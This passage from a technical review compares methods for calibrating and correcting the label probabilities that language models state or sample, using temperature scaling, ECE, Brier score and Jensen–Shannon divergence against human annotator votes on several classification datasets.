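So each zero on a correct label adds 6.6 more to the log loss under the logarithmic method than under direct scaling. Under direct scaling, each confident right answer has a loss of about 0.1, because no label can get more than 518/577, or 0.90. Together, these effects would produce the gap of 0.65 between Claude 3's two log losses on MASSIVE if the model had written zero for the correct intent on about 11% of the commands. It got about 20% of them wrong, so it would have to have written zero for the correct intent in a little over half of its errors, which is plausible for a model that writes mostly zeros.

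The main table allows a rough check. Moving from t = 1 to t = 1.67 cuts the log loss for each zero from 20.7 to 12.4, and Claude 3's log loss on MASSIVE fell by 0.96. If zeros caused the entire fall, they affected about 11.5% of the commands, nearly the same share.

Zeros may also explain why direct scaling had the lower ECE on MASSIVE. The logarithmic method barely changes a written 1.0 because the other labels are too close to zero to gain much, so the top probability stays above 0.999. Direct scaling lowers it to 0.90, which is a good correction if models are right on about nine in ten of the commands for which they write 1.0. This ceiling did not suit Emotion, where direct scaling had the higher ECE for all three models.

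A user can get the same protection deliberately by choosing a larger replacement for zero. The next table shows the result of each option for the answer with one 1 and 59 zeros.

| Method | Probability of the chosen intent | Log loss if another intent is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithms, t = 1.6, adding 10⁻⁹ | 1.00 | 13.0 |
| Logarithms, t = 1.6, adding 10⁻⁴ | 0.84 | 5.9 |
| Direct scaling, t = 0.16 | 0.90 | 6.4 |

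Adding 10⁻⁴ makes the logarithmic method behave much like direct scaling on such answers, while keeping the ratios between larger probabilities. The best temperature would also change, so one should refit it after choosing the constant. The constant could be larger with two or three labels, but with sixty, adding 0.001 to every label's probability would lower that of the chosen intent to about 0.56, which is far too much.

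These results are therefore weak evidence for the second softmax itself, but better evidence that the treatment of zeros can matter more than the choice of rescaling method. Anyone who publishes a log loss for stated distributions should report the constant used for zeros.

### Better ECE with a worse distribution

In one row of the main table, Claude 3 on Emotion, rescaling halved ECE from 7.8 to 3.9 but raised log loss from 2.11 to 2.30. The temperature of 0.83 sharpened the distributions, which brought the top probabilities closer to the model's accuracy. It also lowered the small probabilities, so the log loss on an example where the model gave the correct emotion zero probability rose from 20.7 to 25.

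The researchers say they fitted this temperature by minimising either log loss or ECE. They probably used ECE here, because log loss rose, and a search for the lowest log loss could have kept t = 1 and left the score unchanged. If they used ECE throughout, the log losses in the appendix don't show the best that either method could achieve.

ECE can miss large errors in the probabilities below the top one. As an extreme example, suppose a classifier gives every text 0.8 for one label, 0.2 for a second and 0 for a third, but the first label is correct 80% of the time and the third is correct the other 20%. ECE is zero, even though the classifier has swapped the probabilities of the second and third labels. The Brier score would reveal the error, and because it can't exceed 2 for any single text, it avoids the problems that zeros cause for log loss. It is probably the safer score to fit a temperature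 on for someone who plans to use more than the top probability.

### Results from newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the three-dataset test with stated distributions from newer models, but several have measured related things. One of them, *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026), includes the MASSIVE intents. It puts labelled examples in the prompt and obtains a full token readout, even for intents that take several tokens.

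They corrected the probabilities in two ways. The first was temperature scaling, fitted on the model's predictions for the labelled examples already in the prompt. The second used a small network to estimate, from the same predictions, the chance that the model's next answer is right, and then set the temperature so that the top label gets this probability. They trained the network on other models and tasks. The table shows ECE, computed with a smoothed version of the usual bins, for prompts with randomly chosen examples.

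| Model | MASSIVE, before | Temperature scaling | Trained network | Average of eight datasets, before | Temperature scaling | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 21.2 | 8.8 | 4.9 | 25.7 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 17.2 | 8.0 | 4.1 | 20.9 | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.7 | 7.0 | 4.5 | 10.2 | 7.3 | 4.9 |

On MASSIVE, which has a long list of intents as labels, two of the three models had an ECE below their average. The worst result for two of the three models came from WildGuard, a test of spotting harmful prompts that has fewer labels, where Phi-4-mini had an ECE of 46.5. This is evidence against the idea that long label sets make calibration poor.

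Calibration depended heavily on the examples in the prompt. When Dhar and colleagues chose examples similar to the command in question, Phi-4-mini's ECE on MASSIVE before any correction fell from 21.2 to 10.7. Temperature scaling usually helped, but with so few labelled examples it could worsen calibration when a model was already well calibrated. On a test of product reviews, it raised Qwen's ECE from 4.9 to 7.0.

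They also estimated Phi-4-mini's probabilities from 20 sampled labels per text. The trained network worked better than temperature scaling on these noisy estimates. They explain that the correct label sometimes gets far too low a probability, and a few such cases strongly influence the fitted temperature. Written zeros affect temperature scaling in the same way.

*Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) is more similar to the Emotion experiment. In this study, models classified social media texts from ten datasets, in five languages, as joy, sadness, anger or fear. The study mainly tested decision models, which take a question with fixed options and return a probability for each. These included Jev, described earlier, and a similar service from OpenAI. The comparison models were two Qwen models, using token readouts, and an older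 kind of text classifier fine-tuned on each dataset. To rescale the probabilities, Piccolo and colleagues fitted a temperature on one half of each test set and applied it to the other.

| System | ECE before | ECE after | Brier before | Brier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 9.8 | 4.7 | 0.286 | 0.270 |
| OpenAI Decisions | 9.0 | 4.1 | 0.280 | 0.265 |
| Strands Decider 2B | 8.8 | 3.7 | 0.301 | 0.292 |
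| Qwen3.5-2B, token readout | 10.4 | 5.8 | 0.403 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, token readout | 7.4 | 4.6 | 0.309 | 0.301 |
| Fine-tuned classifier, same dataset | 12.9 | 4.7 | 0.305 | 0.272 |
| Fine-tuned classifier, other datasets | 22.6 | 5.9 | 0.527 | 0.440 |

After rescaling, every system had an ECE between 3.7 and 5.9, but their Brier scores differed widely. Rescaling can correct general overconfidence, but it can't add information that a weak classifier lacks. The average temperature was 2.8 for the fine-tuned classifiers, about 1.4 for Jev and OpenAI's service, and 0.8 for Strands, which was slightly underconfident.

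Label conventions also mattered here. On GoEmotions, a dataset of Reddit posts, Jev assigned 475 of the 2,034 texts labeled joy to anger or sadness, compared with 166 for the classifier trained on that dataset. GoEmotions counts many finer positive emotions as joy, and Piccolo and colleagues suggest that a model can't learn this convention without training on the dataset.

### Stated confidence on social science texts

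The broadest recent evidence on numbers that chat models write themselves concerns a single confidence rather than a distribution. Ibrahim and Zaki added one line to each prompt, asking for a confidence from 0 to 100. They report the median ECE over fifteen tasks and compare it with Jev's, which they calculated from the probabilities it returns. The table lists three tasks separately: classifying the role of a comment in a Reddit discussion, recognising features of Indian English, and rating empathy in peer support messages.

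| Model | Median of 15 tasks | Discussion roles | Indian English | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 27.2 | 51.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.3 | 6.2 | 28.0 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 26.5 | 53.2 |
| Jev | 15.7 | 9.6 | 6.3 | 53.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.7 | 21.0 | 50.2 | 48.0 |

Other medians ranged up to 33.3 for GPT-5.6 Luna, so the choice of model matters. But the same model's calibration can also vary widely between tasks. Opus 5's ECE was nearly ten times higher on empathy than on discussion roles. The ranking of models also changes between datasets. On Indian English, for example, Jev was far better calibrated than the others.

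The empathy task has three labels, and these models got only 37% to 39% of the texts right while remaining highly confident. An older classifier trained on this dataset had reached a macro-F1 of 0.72, against 0.30 for Opus 5, so the labels follow a pattern that a model can learn from examples, but the prompts evidently failed to convey it. Because the models' confidence did not reveal this failure, Ibrahim and Zaki recommend checking a small labelled sample for each new task.

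On the Emotion dataset, the ECE of single confidences was 13.7 for Opus 5 and 42.5 for Mistral Medium 3.5. The written distributions from 2024 had ECEs between 7.1 and 16.9 on the same dataset, although they came from much weaker models. This agrees with Ante Wang and colleagues' finding that distributions are better calibrated than single confidences in question answering. The comparison is only suggestive, because the prompts and the samples of texts also differed.

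Single confidences were also poorly calibrated on other ratings of text. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2's stated confidence had an ECE of 53.4 on ratings of emotional arousal and 50.7 on humour. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence had ECEs of 47.5 and 41.3 on the same ratings, and averaging the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead cut these by about half, to 19.4 and 22.8.

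### Where one temperature is not enough

A temperature fitted on one dataset may not suit another. When Piccolo and colleagues applied their fine-tuned classifiers to unfamiliar datasets, a temperature from the original dataset lowered ECE from around 20 to between 10 and 12. Fitting a new temperature on labelled texts from the unfamiliar dataset lowered ECE to 5.9. Ibrahim and Zaki had more success with a temperature from three pilot tasks, which moved several inexpensive language models ahead of Jev on the other tasks. For an overconfident model, a temperature from another dataset or task seems better than none, but not as good as one fitted on labelled examples of the actual task.

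The temperature a model needs may depend on the number of options. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* fitted separate temperatures for an open decision model called Laya by question type and number of options. For questions with eleven or more options, Laya's software already applied a temperature of 0.5, which sharpened the probabilities when they needed flattening. The published probabilities needed a further temperature of 4.2, so the software should have applied 0.5 × 4.2, or 2.1.

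Temperature scaling also has a limit when there is only a single confidence to correct. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula for a confidence c:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}\right)$$

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). As t grows, the result approaches 0.5 but never passes it, so a confidence of 0.9 could fall no lower than 0.5 on the empathy task, where Opus 5 was right only 39% of the time. A full distribution over the three labels could be flattened as far as one third for each label. Platt scaling, which multiplies the logarithm by one fitted number and adds another, removes the 0.5 limit for single confidences.

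For long label sets, one can also avoid written zeros by asking for a short ranked list instead of a number for every label. In *LAVA*, Chen, McCormick and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 choose among 34 causes of adult death, based on interviews with relatives. They asked for at most five causes, in order, with a confidence of high, medium or low. They then gave each rank a fitted weight and divided the remaining probability among the other causes according to how common each was in the training data. If the five weights added up to 0.9, the other 29 causes would share 0.1, so any cause that occurred in the training data would get more than zero.

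The correction uses weights fitted to match the overall share of deaths from each cause, which doesn't ensure that the probabilities for individual deaths are calibrated. On a scale where 1 means the estimated shares are exactly right, the correction raised the average score over six locations from 0.73 to 0.77. It helped at five locations, but on the Tanzanian island of Pemba the score fell from 0.58 to 0.53.

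## Do the distributions match the spread of human judgments?

Calibration compares a model's probabilities with correct labels, so it is hard to apply when readers disagree about which label is correct. Suppose three of five annotators call a news sentence opinion and two call it factual. A dataset that keeps only the majority vote records "opinion", so a model that writes 1.0 for opinion gets a perfect Brier score and log loss, even though its answer is 40 percentage points above the share of annotators who chose that label. Conversely, Baan and colleagues tested an oracle classifier that reproduced annotators' votes exactly, and ECE penalised it for doing so.

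### Measuring the distance from a split vote

The most common score for this purpose is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). It compares the human label distribution p and the model's distribution q with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} p_k \log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} q_k \log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k}$$

The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no label in common. It stays finite even if the model gives a label zero probability, because m is never less than half of p.

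For the sentence above, p is 0.6 for opinion and 0.4 for factual. If the model writes 1 and 0, the average m is 0.8 and 0.2. The first sum is 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.2) = 0.151, and the second is log₂(1/0.8) = 0.322. Half of their total is 0.236. The table shows the result for other answers.

| Opinion | Factual | JSD from the 3–2 vote | Top label matches the majority? |
|---|---|---|---|
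| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.236 | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.091 | yes |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.008 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.029 | no |

The last answer gets the majority label wrong, but it is much closer to the distribution of human votes than the answer in the first row, which puts all its probability on one label. Predicting the majority label is therefore a different skill from predicting how the votes split.

Small panels keep the average JSD above zero even for a model that gives the true proportions. If 60% of all readers would choose opinion, five annotators will often split 4–1 or 2–3, and a model that always wrote 0.6 and 0.4 would have an average JSD of about 0.05 against such panels. Some papers also report the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence and therefore a larger number, so the 0.236 above becomes 0.49.

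### Asking for the split or sampling it

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared stated and sampled distributions in 120 pairs of experiments. Within each pair, only the method of obtaining the distribution differed. The pairs covered four model sizes from 8 to 70 billion parameters, three kinds of reasoning, five datasets, and prompts with and without labelled examples.

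Every question had two possible answers, so one number gave the full distribution. The datasets covered hate speech, people's preferences between chatbot replies, and whether a post contained positive, negative or ambiguous emotions. For the stated distribution, the model estimated the share of annotators who would say yes. The sampled distribution came from asking the model ten times for the most likely human label.

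Ni and colleagues assessed predictions of disagreement by correlating the model's variance with the human variance, p(1 − p), where p is the share of yes votes. This variance is highest for an even split. They also calculated the average gap between the true and predicted shares of yes votes. To measure how well each method predicted the majority label, they used the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false positives.

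| Measure | Pairs in which the stated distribution did better |
|---|---|
| Correlation with human variance, random texts | 95.0% |
| Gap from the human share, random texts | 92.5% |
| Gap from the human share, contested texts | 98.3% |
| F1 for the majority label, random texts | 28.3% |

The prompts probably explain part of this result. A model that correctly predicts a 60 to 40 split among annotators, when asked for the most likely label, should give the majority label all ten times. The share of its answers that go to each label then reflects its uncertainty about which label is more common, and is a poor measure of how evenly people divide. It would be fairer to prompt the model each time for the answer of one randomly chosen annotator.

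These percentages count how often the stated distributions did better, not by how much, and the stated distributions were still not very good. On contested texts, at least a third of the annotators chose the minority label, so always answering 50% would have given a gap of at most 0.17. The stated distributions had average gaps of 0.19 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and the kind of reasoning. Users couldn't apply the 50% rule only to contested texts, because they don't know in advance which texts those are, but the comparison shows how strongly the models favored one label.

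Reasoning had mixed effects. The next table gives the gap on contested texts, averaged over the five datasets and over models of up to 671 billion parameters.

| Model | No examples in the prompt | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model, direct answer | 0.260 | 0.243 |
| Ordinary chat model, step-by-step reasoning | 0.211 | 0.238 |
| Reasoning model | 0.246 | 0.264 |

The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it, whose training relied on problems with one checkable answer. They did worse than ordinary chat models in 82% of comparisons on contested texts, and forcing them to think longer rarely helped. Without examples in the prompt, however, they did better on average than chat models that answered directly, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem.

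Ni and colleagues read 40 texts on which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave different answers. In 85% of cases, R1's responses focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's discussed how people from different backgrounds might react. Training on problems with a single right answer is a plausible cause of this difference. R1 is an early reasoning model, and newer ones may behave differently.

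Small classifiers trained on thousands of texts with repeated human labels usually did better than any of the language models. On hate speech, the better classifier's correlation with human variance was 0.55, compared with 0.46 for the best language model. But on chatbot preferences, the classifiers reached 0.02 at best, compared with 0.23 for the best language model.

### Evidence that the match is poor

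*Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models with seven or eight billion parameters on hate speech, offensive language and abuse of chatbots. When asked for a probability for each of two labels, the models tended to repeat stock answers such as 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.8 and 0.2. This is a more serious problem than the rounding described earlier, because a text that annotators disagree about may get the same pair as one they all agree on. Asking for each imaginary annotator's vote didn't solve the problem, because the models often gave every annotator the same vote.

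Muscato and colleagues mostly got closer to the human votes by asking for a single label and reading its token probabilities. The table shows each method's best result without examples in the prompt. The score is cross-entropy, which here amounts to log loss averaged over the annotators' votes, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Stated distribution | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.52 | 0.35 |
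| Offensive language | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Abuse of chatbots | 0.42 | 0.23 |

This weakens the case for using stated distributions from small models when their token probabilities are available. It doesn't directly contradict Ni and colleagues, who compared stated distributions with repeated samples and didn't test token probabilities.

A second discouraging result concerns only sampled distributions, because the researchers never asked the models for probabilities. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave four models 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions and had them list all the emotions expressed in each comment, choosing from 28 labels. Each model labeled each comment 40 times, ten times at each of four sampling temperatures. The shares of answers naming each emotion formed the model's distribution for that comment.

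| Model | JSD from human votes | After the best correction |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on GoEmotions | 0.299 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.449 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.558 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.500 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.518 |

Isotonic regression was the best correction for three of the models. For each emotion, it fits a curve that never decreases and maps the model's share to the human share. It lowered JSD by 12% to 14% for these models but made Qwen worse. Temperature scaling helped Qwen by only about 1%.

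Much of the gap was present even when annotators agreed. On comments that all annotators had given the same emotion, RoBERTa's JSD was only 0.10, while the language models' ranged from 0.31 to 0.56. Three of the four models named disapproval and annoyance far more often than people did. They seem to have applied the labels differently from the annotators, like the models in the previous section that lacked information about a dataset's conventions. The models did best on emotions with obvious keywords, such as gratitude, and worst on ones that depend on context, such as realization.

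The test was also unusually hard. Each comment had only three to five annotators, and for a quarter of the sampled comments no two annotators shared a label, compared with 6% in the full dataset. RoBERTa's lead may be somewhat inflated, because Inoshita and colleagues sampled from the whole dataset and may have included comments RoBERTa was trained on.

Asking for a distribution doesn't guarantee a better match with human votes on these comments. In the SHALA-LLM experiments, Wu and colleagues asked an untrained seven-billion-parameter model for distributions over seven broad groups of GoEmotions labels. Its average Jensen–Shannon distance from the human votes was 0.681. This implies an average divergence of at least 0.46, which is within the range for the sampled distributions.

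### Three current models against human votes

Newer and larger models do better, at least on some texts. Wang and Li compared the distributions written by GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B with human votes on 3,575 news sentences (five votes each) and 2,235 online comments (two to five votes each). They left out the protest reports, which have only one human label each. The prompts asked how likely each label was to be appropriate, without mentioning annotators. For comparison, they also replaced each distribution with one that gave its top label a probability of 1.

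| Texts | Model | JSD, full distribution | JSD, top label alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.157 | 0.294 |
| News sentences | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.130 | 0.259 |
| News sentences | Qwen3-32B | 0.162 | 0.303 |
| Online comments | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.268 | 0.293 |
| Online comments | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.178 | 0.232 |
| Online comments | Qwen3-32B | 0.280 | 0.332 |

The full distribution was closer to the votes in all six comparisons, but a probability of 1 is a bad prediction whenever people disagree, so almost any hedging helps. For the 3–2 vote above, replacing 1.0 with a fixed 0.8 would lower JSD from 0.236 to 0.035 without using any information about the sentence. Some of the improvement in the table could have come from hedging alone.

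A second analysis by Wang and Li is better evidence because it holds the top label fixed. Among the sentences that a model labelled factual, those with a higher probability for "factual" generally had more annotators who chose that label. The same was true of "writer's opinion" for all three models. The pattern did not appear for "mixed", so a higher probability for that label doesn't imply that more people would choose it.

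Luna's distributions improved little on its top labels for the online comments, probably because most of them put nearly all the probability on one label, which makes a distribution almost the same as the label alone. Luna gave its top label a probability of at least 0.95 on 88% of the comments, compared with 52% for Qwen and 6% for Sonnet.

### Correcting a regression with human labels

Even imperfect probabilities helped Wang and Li compare groups of texts, such as sentences from left-leaning and centrist outlets, in the regression study described earlier. The study's target was the annotators' majority label, not the share of annotators who chose each label.

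Consider the simpler task of estimating the share of opinion among 1,000 news sentences. The correction has four steps:

1. The model writes a probability of opinion for every sentence. These probabilities average 0.40.
2. People label 100 randomly chosen sentences and call 30% of them opinion.
3. On the same 100 sentences, the model's probabilities average 0.38, so they are 0.08 too high.
4. The researcher subtracts 0.08 from the overall average, which gives 0.32.

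For a regression, Wang and Li make the same adjustment sentence by sentence. If q is the model's probability, y is 1 when the human label is opinion and 0 otherwise, and π is the chance that a sentence is in the human sample, the adjusted value is

$$\tilde{y}_i = q_i + \frac{S_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - q_i)$$

Here S is 1 for sentences in the human sample and 0 for all others, so the others keep the model's probability. In the example π is 0.1, so each difference is multiplied by ten, because each labelled sentence represents ten sentences. The regression then uses the adjusted values in place of human labels.

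The remaining error depends on how much the differences y − q vary from one sentence to the next. Suppose a model's top label is "opinion" for two equally large groups of sentences. The model gives that label a probability of 0.95 in one group and 0.55 in the other, and people choose it at exactly those rates. With the written probabilities, the differences average zero in both groups. With the top label alone, q is always 1 and the differences average −0.05 in the first group and −0.45 in the second, so the estimate also depends on how many sentences from each group happen to be in the human sample. In this example, using the probabilities makes the typical error about 11% smaller.

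With this simple correction, the full distributions reduced Wang and Li's errors by up to 21%, as reported earlier. The other version first uses the human sample to train a predictor of the human label from the model's answer, the outlet's leaning and similar facts, and then applies the same adjustment. The predictor can tone down overconfident labels by itself, which is probably why the full distribution helped this version much less.

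The table shows the typical error for Qwen in percentage points. In each pair, the first number is for the full distribution and the second for the top label alone.

| Texts | No correction | Simple correction | Learned correction | Human labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences | 16.80 / 12.27 | 9.82 / 12.40 | 11.30 / 11.51 | 12.35 |
| Online comments | 3.84 / 3.26 | 5.62 / 6.25 | 4.78 / 4.81 | 5.23 |
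| Protest reports | 4.06 / 3.41 | 4.53 / 5.40 | 4.30 / 4.40 | 5.19 |

Without correction, Qwen's distributions did worse than its top labels on all three datasets. These were three of the four cases in which uncorrected distributions didn't help.

Correction didn't always help, because it removes the model's systematic error but adds noise from the small human sample. On the comments and protest reports, the uncorrected distribution had a smaller error than either corrected version in five of six cases. With the simple correction, Qwen's distributions on the comments did worse than the human labels alone. The learned correction with full distributions did better than human labels alone in all nine cases, which makes it the safer choice. A researcher without human labels can't tell whether the model's systematic error is small, as it was for the protest reports, or large, as it was for Qwen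 on the news sentences.

Wang and Li also used a simulation to check whether decimals help just because they are less extreme than zeros and ones. They replaced each top label with a fixed distribution that gave 0.70 to that label and 0.15 to each of the other two. The learned correction then gave exactly the same error as with plain labels, so its gains in the other tests must have come from differences between texts with the same top label.

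### Training on annotators' votes

During SHALA-LLM's training, the model writes four distributions for each text, and each receives the reward

$$r = H(p)\,\bigl[1 - D(\hat{p}, p)\bigr]$$

where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the written distribution and the votes. H is the entropy of the votes, scaled to be 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they divide evenly among all labels. The table compares this reward with one that pays only for probability on the majority label.

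| Average distance from human votes | ChaosNLI | MSP-Podcast (speech) | GoEmotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.375 | 0.640 | 0.681 |
| Majority-label reward | 0.477 | 0.580 | 0.542 |
| Votes as target, without H | 0.192 | 0.550 | 0.449 |
| Votes as target, with H | 0.181 | 0.544 | 0.465 |

Training on votes produced the closest match on all three datasets, but the improvement was much larger on ChaosNLI. ChaosNLI has 100 annotators per item, so its vote distributions are much less noisy than those of the emotion datasets, which have only a handful of votes per text. Training on the majority label made the match worse on ChaosNLI but better on both emotion datasets, perhaps because the untrained model was so poor at naming emotions that any training helped.

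The factor H seems to do very little, judging by Wu and colleagues' formulas, although they present it as a way to give contested texts more influence. The training method subtracts the average reward for a text from each reply's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Two replies with rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 end up with +1 and −1, and they still do if H halves the rewards to 0.4 and 0.3. The main exception is a unanimous text, for which H is zero and every reply gets a reward of zero. The small differences between the last two rows, which go in both directions and come from single training runs, are probably mostly chance.

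In one ChaosNLI example, annotators judged how two statements about economists growing tired of clever analyses were related. Entailment, meaning that the second statement followed from the first, was chosen by 45%, neutral by 17%, and contradiction by 38%. The untrained model gave contradiction a probability of 1 and wrote that there were no other valid interpretations. The trained model gave contradiction 0.30, neutral 0.50, and entailment 0.20. JSD fell from 0.41 to 0.10, even though the trained model's top label, neutral, was the one that the fewest annotators had chosen.

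### Correcting the numbers instead of the model

Adjusting a model's probabilities takes less compute than changing the model itself. Kambhatla and colleagues did this for 15 models on 92 questions from three opinion surveys, so their results concern people's views, not labels for texts. They fitted a regression that turns each probability from the model into an estimate of the share of people who chose that answer, then rescaled the estimates to sum to 1. They scored the match with people's answers from 0 to 100, penalising misplaced probability more the further it was from where it belonged on the answer scale.

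For the five main models, correction raised the average score from 80.1 to 85.1 for stated distributions and from 64.0 to 84.6 for distributions from five sampled answers. Across all models and methods, it raised the score by an average of 16.3 points, and one to ten human distributions were usually enough to fit it.

On the World Values Survey, the corrected stated distributions from Claude 3.5, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral Large all scored exactly 80.3, up from 75.2, 64.6 and 72.8. The three models also had identical corrected scores within each of three income groups. The simplest explanation is that the correction had learned to return something like an even split for every question, regardless of the models' numbers, which would also explain why it worked so well with so little data. An even split can beat an overconfident model on average, but it doesn't identify which questions divide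 people.

The method is also inherently limited because it corrects each probability using only that probability's value. In the paper's example, a model assigns 0.2 to each of two answers, but 50% of people choose one and 10% choose the other. The regression has to give both answers the same corrected value.

Models' answers can also overstate how much opinion depends on group membership, which matters when a prompt asks how, say, conservative readers would label a text. In the survey experiment described earlier, Zihan Chen and colleagues found that political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Overstating the effect of group membership this much makes each group look far more united than it is.
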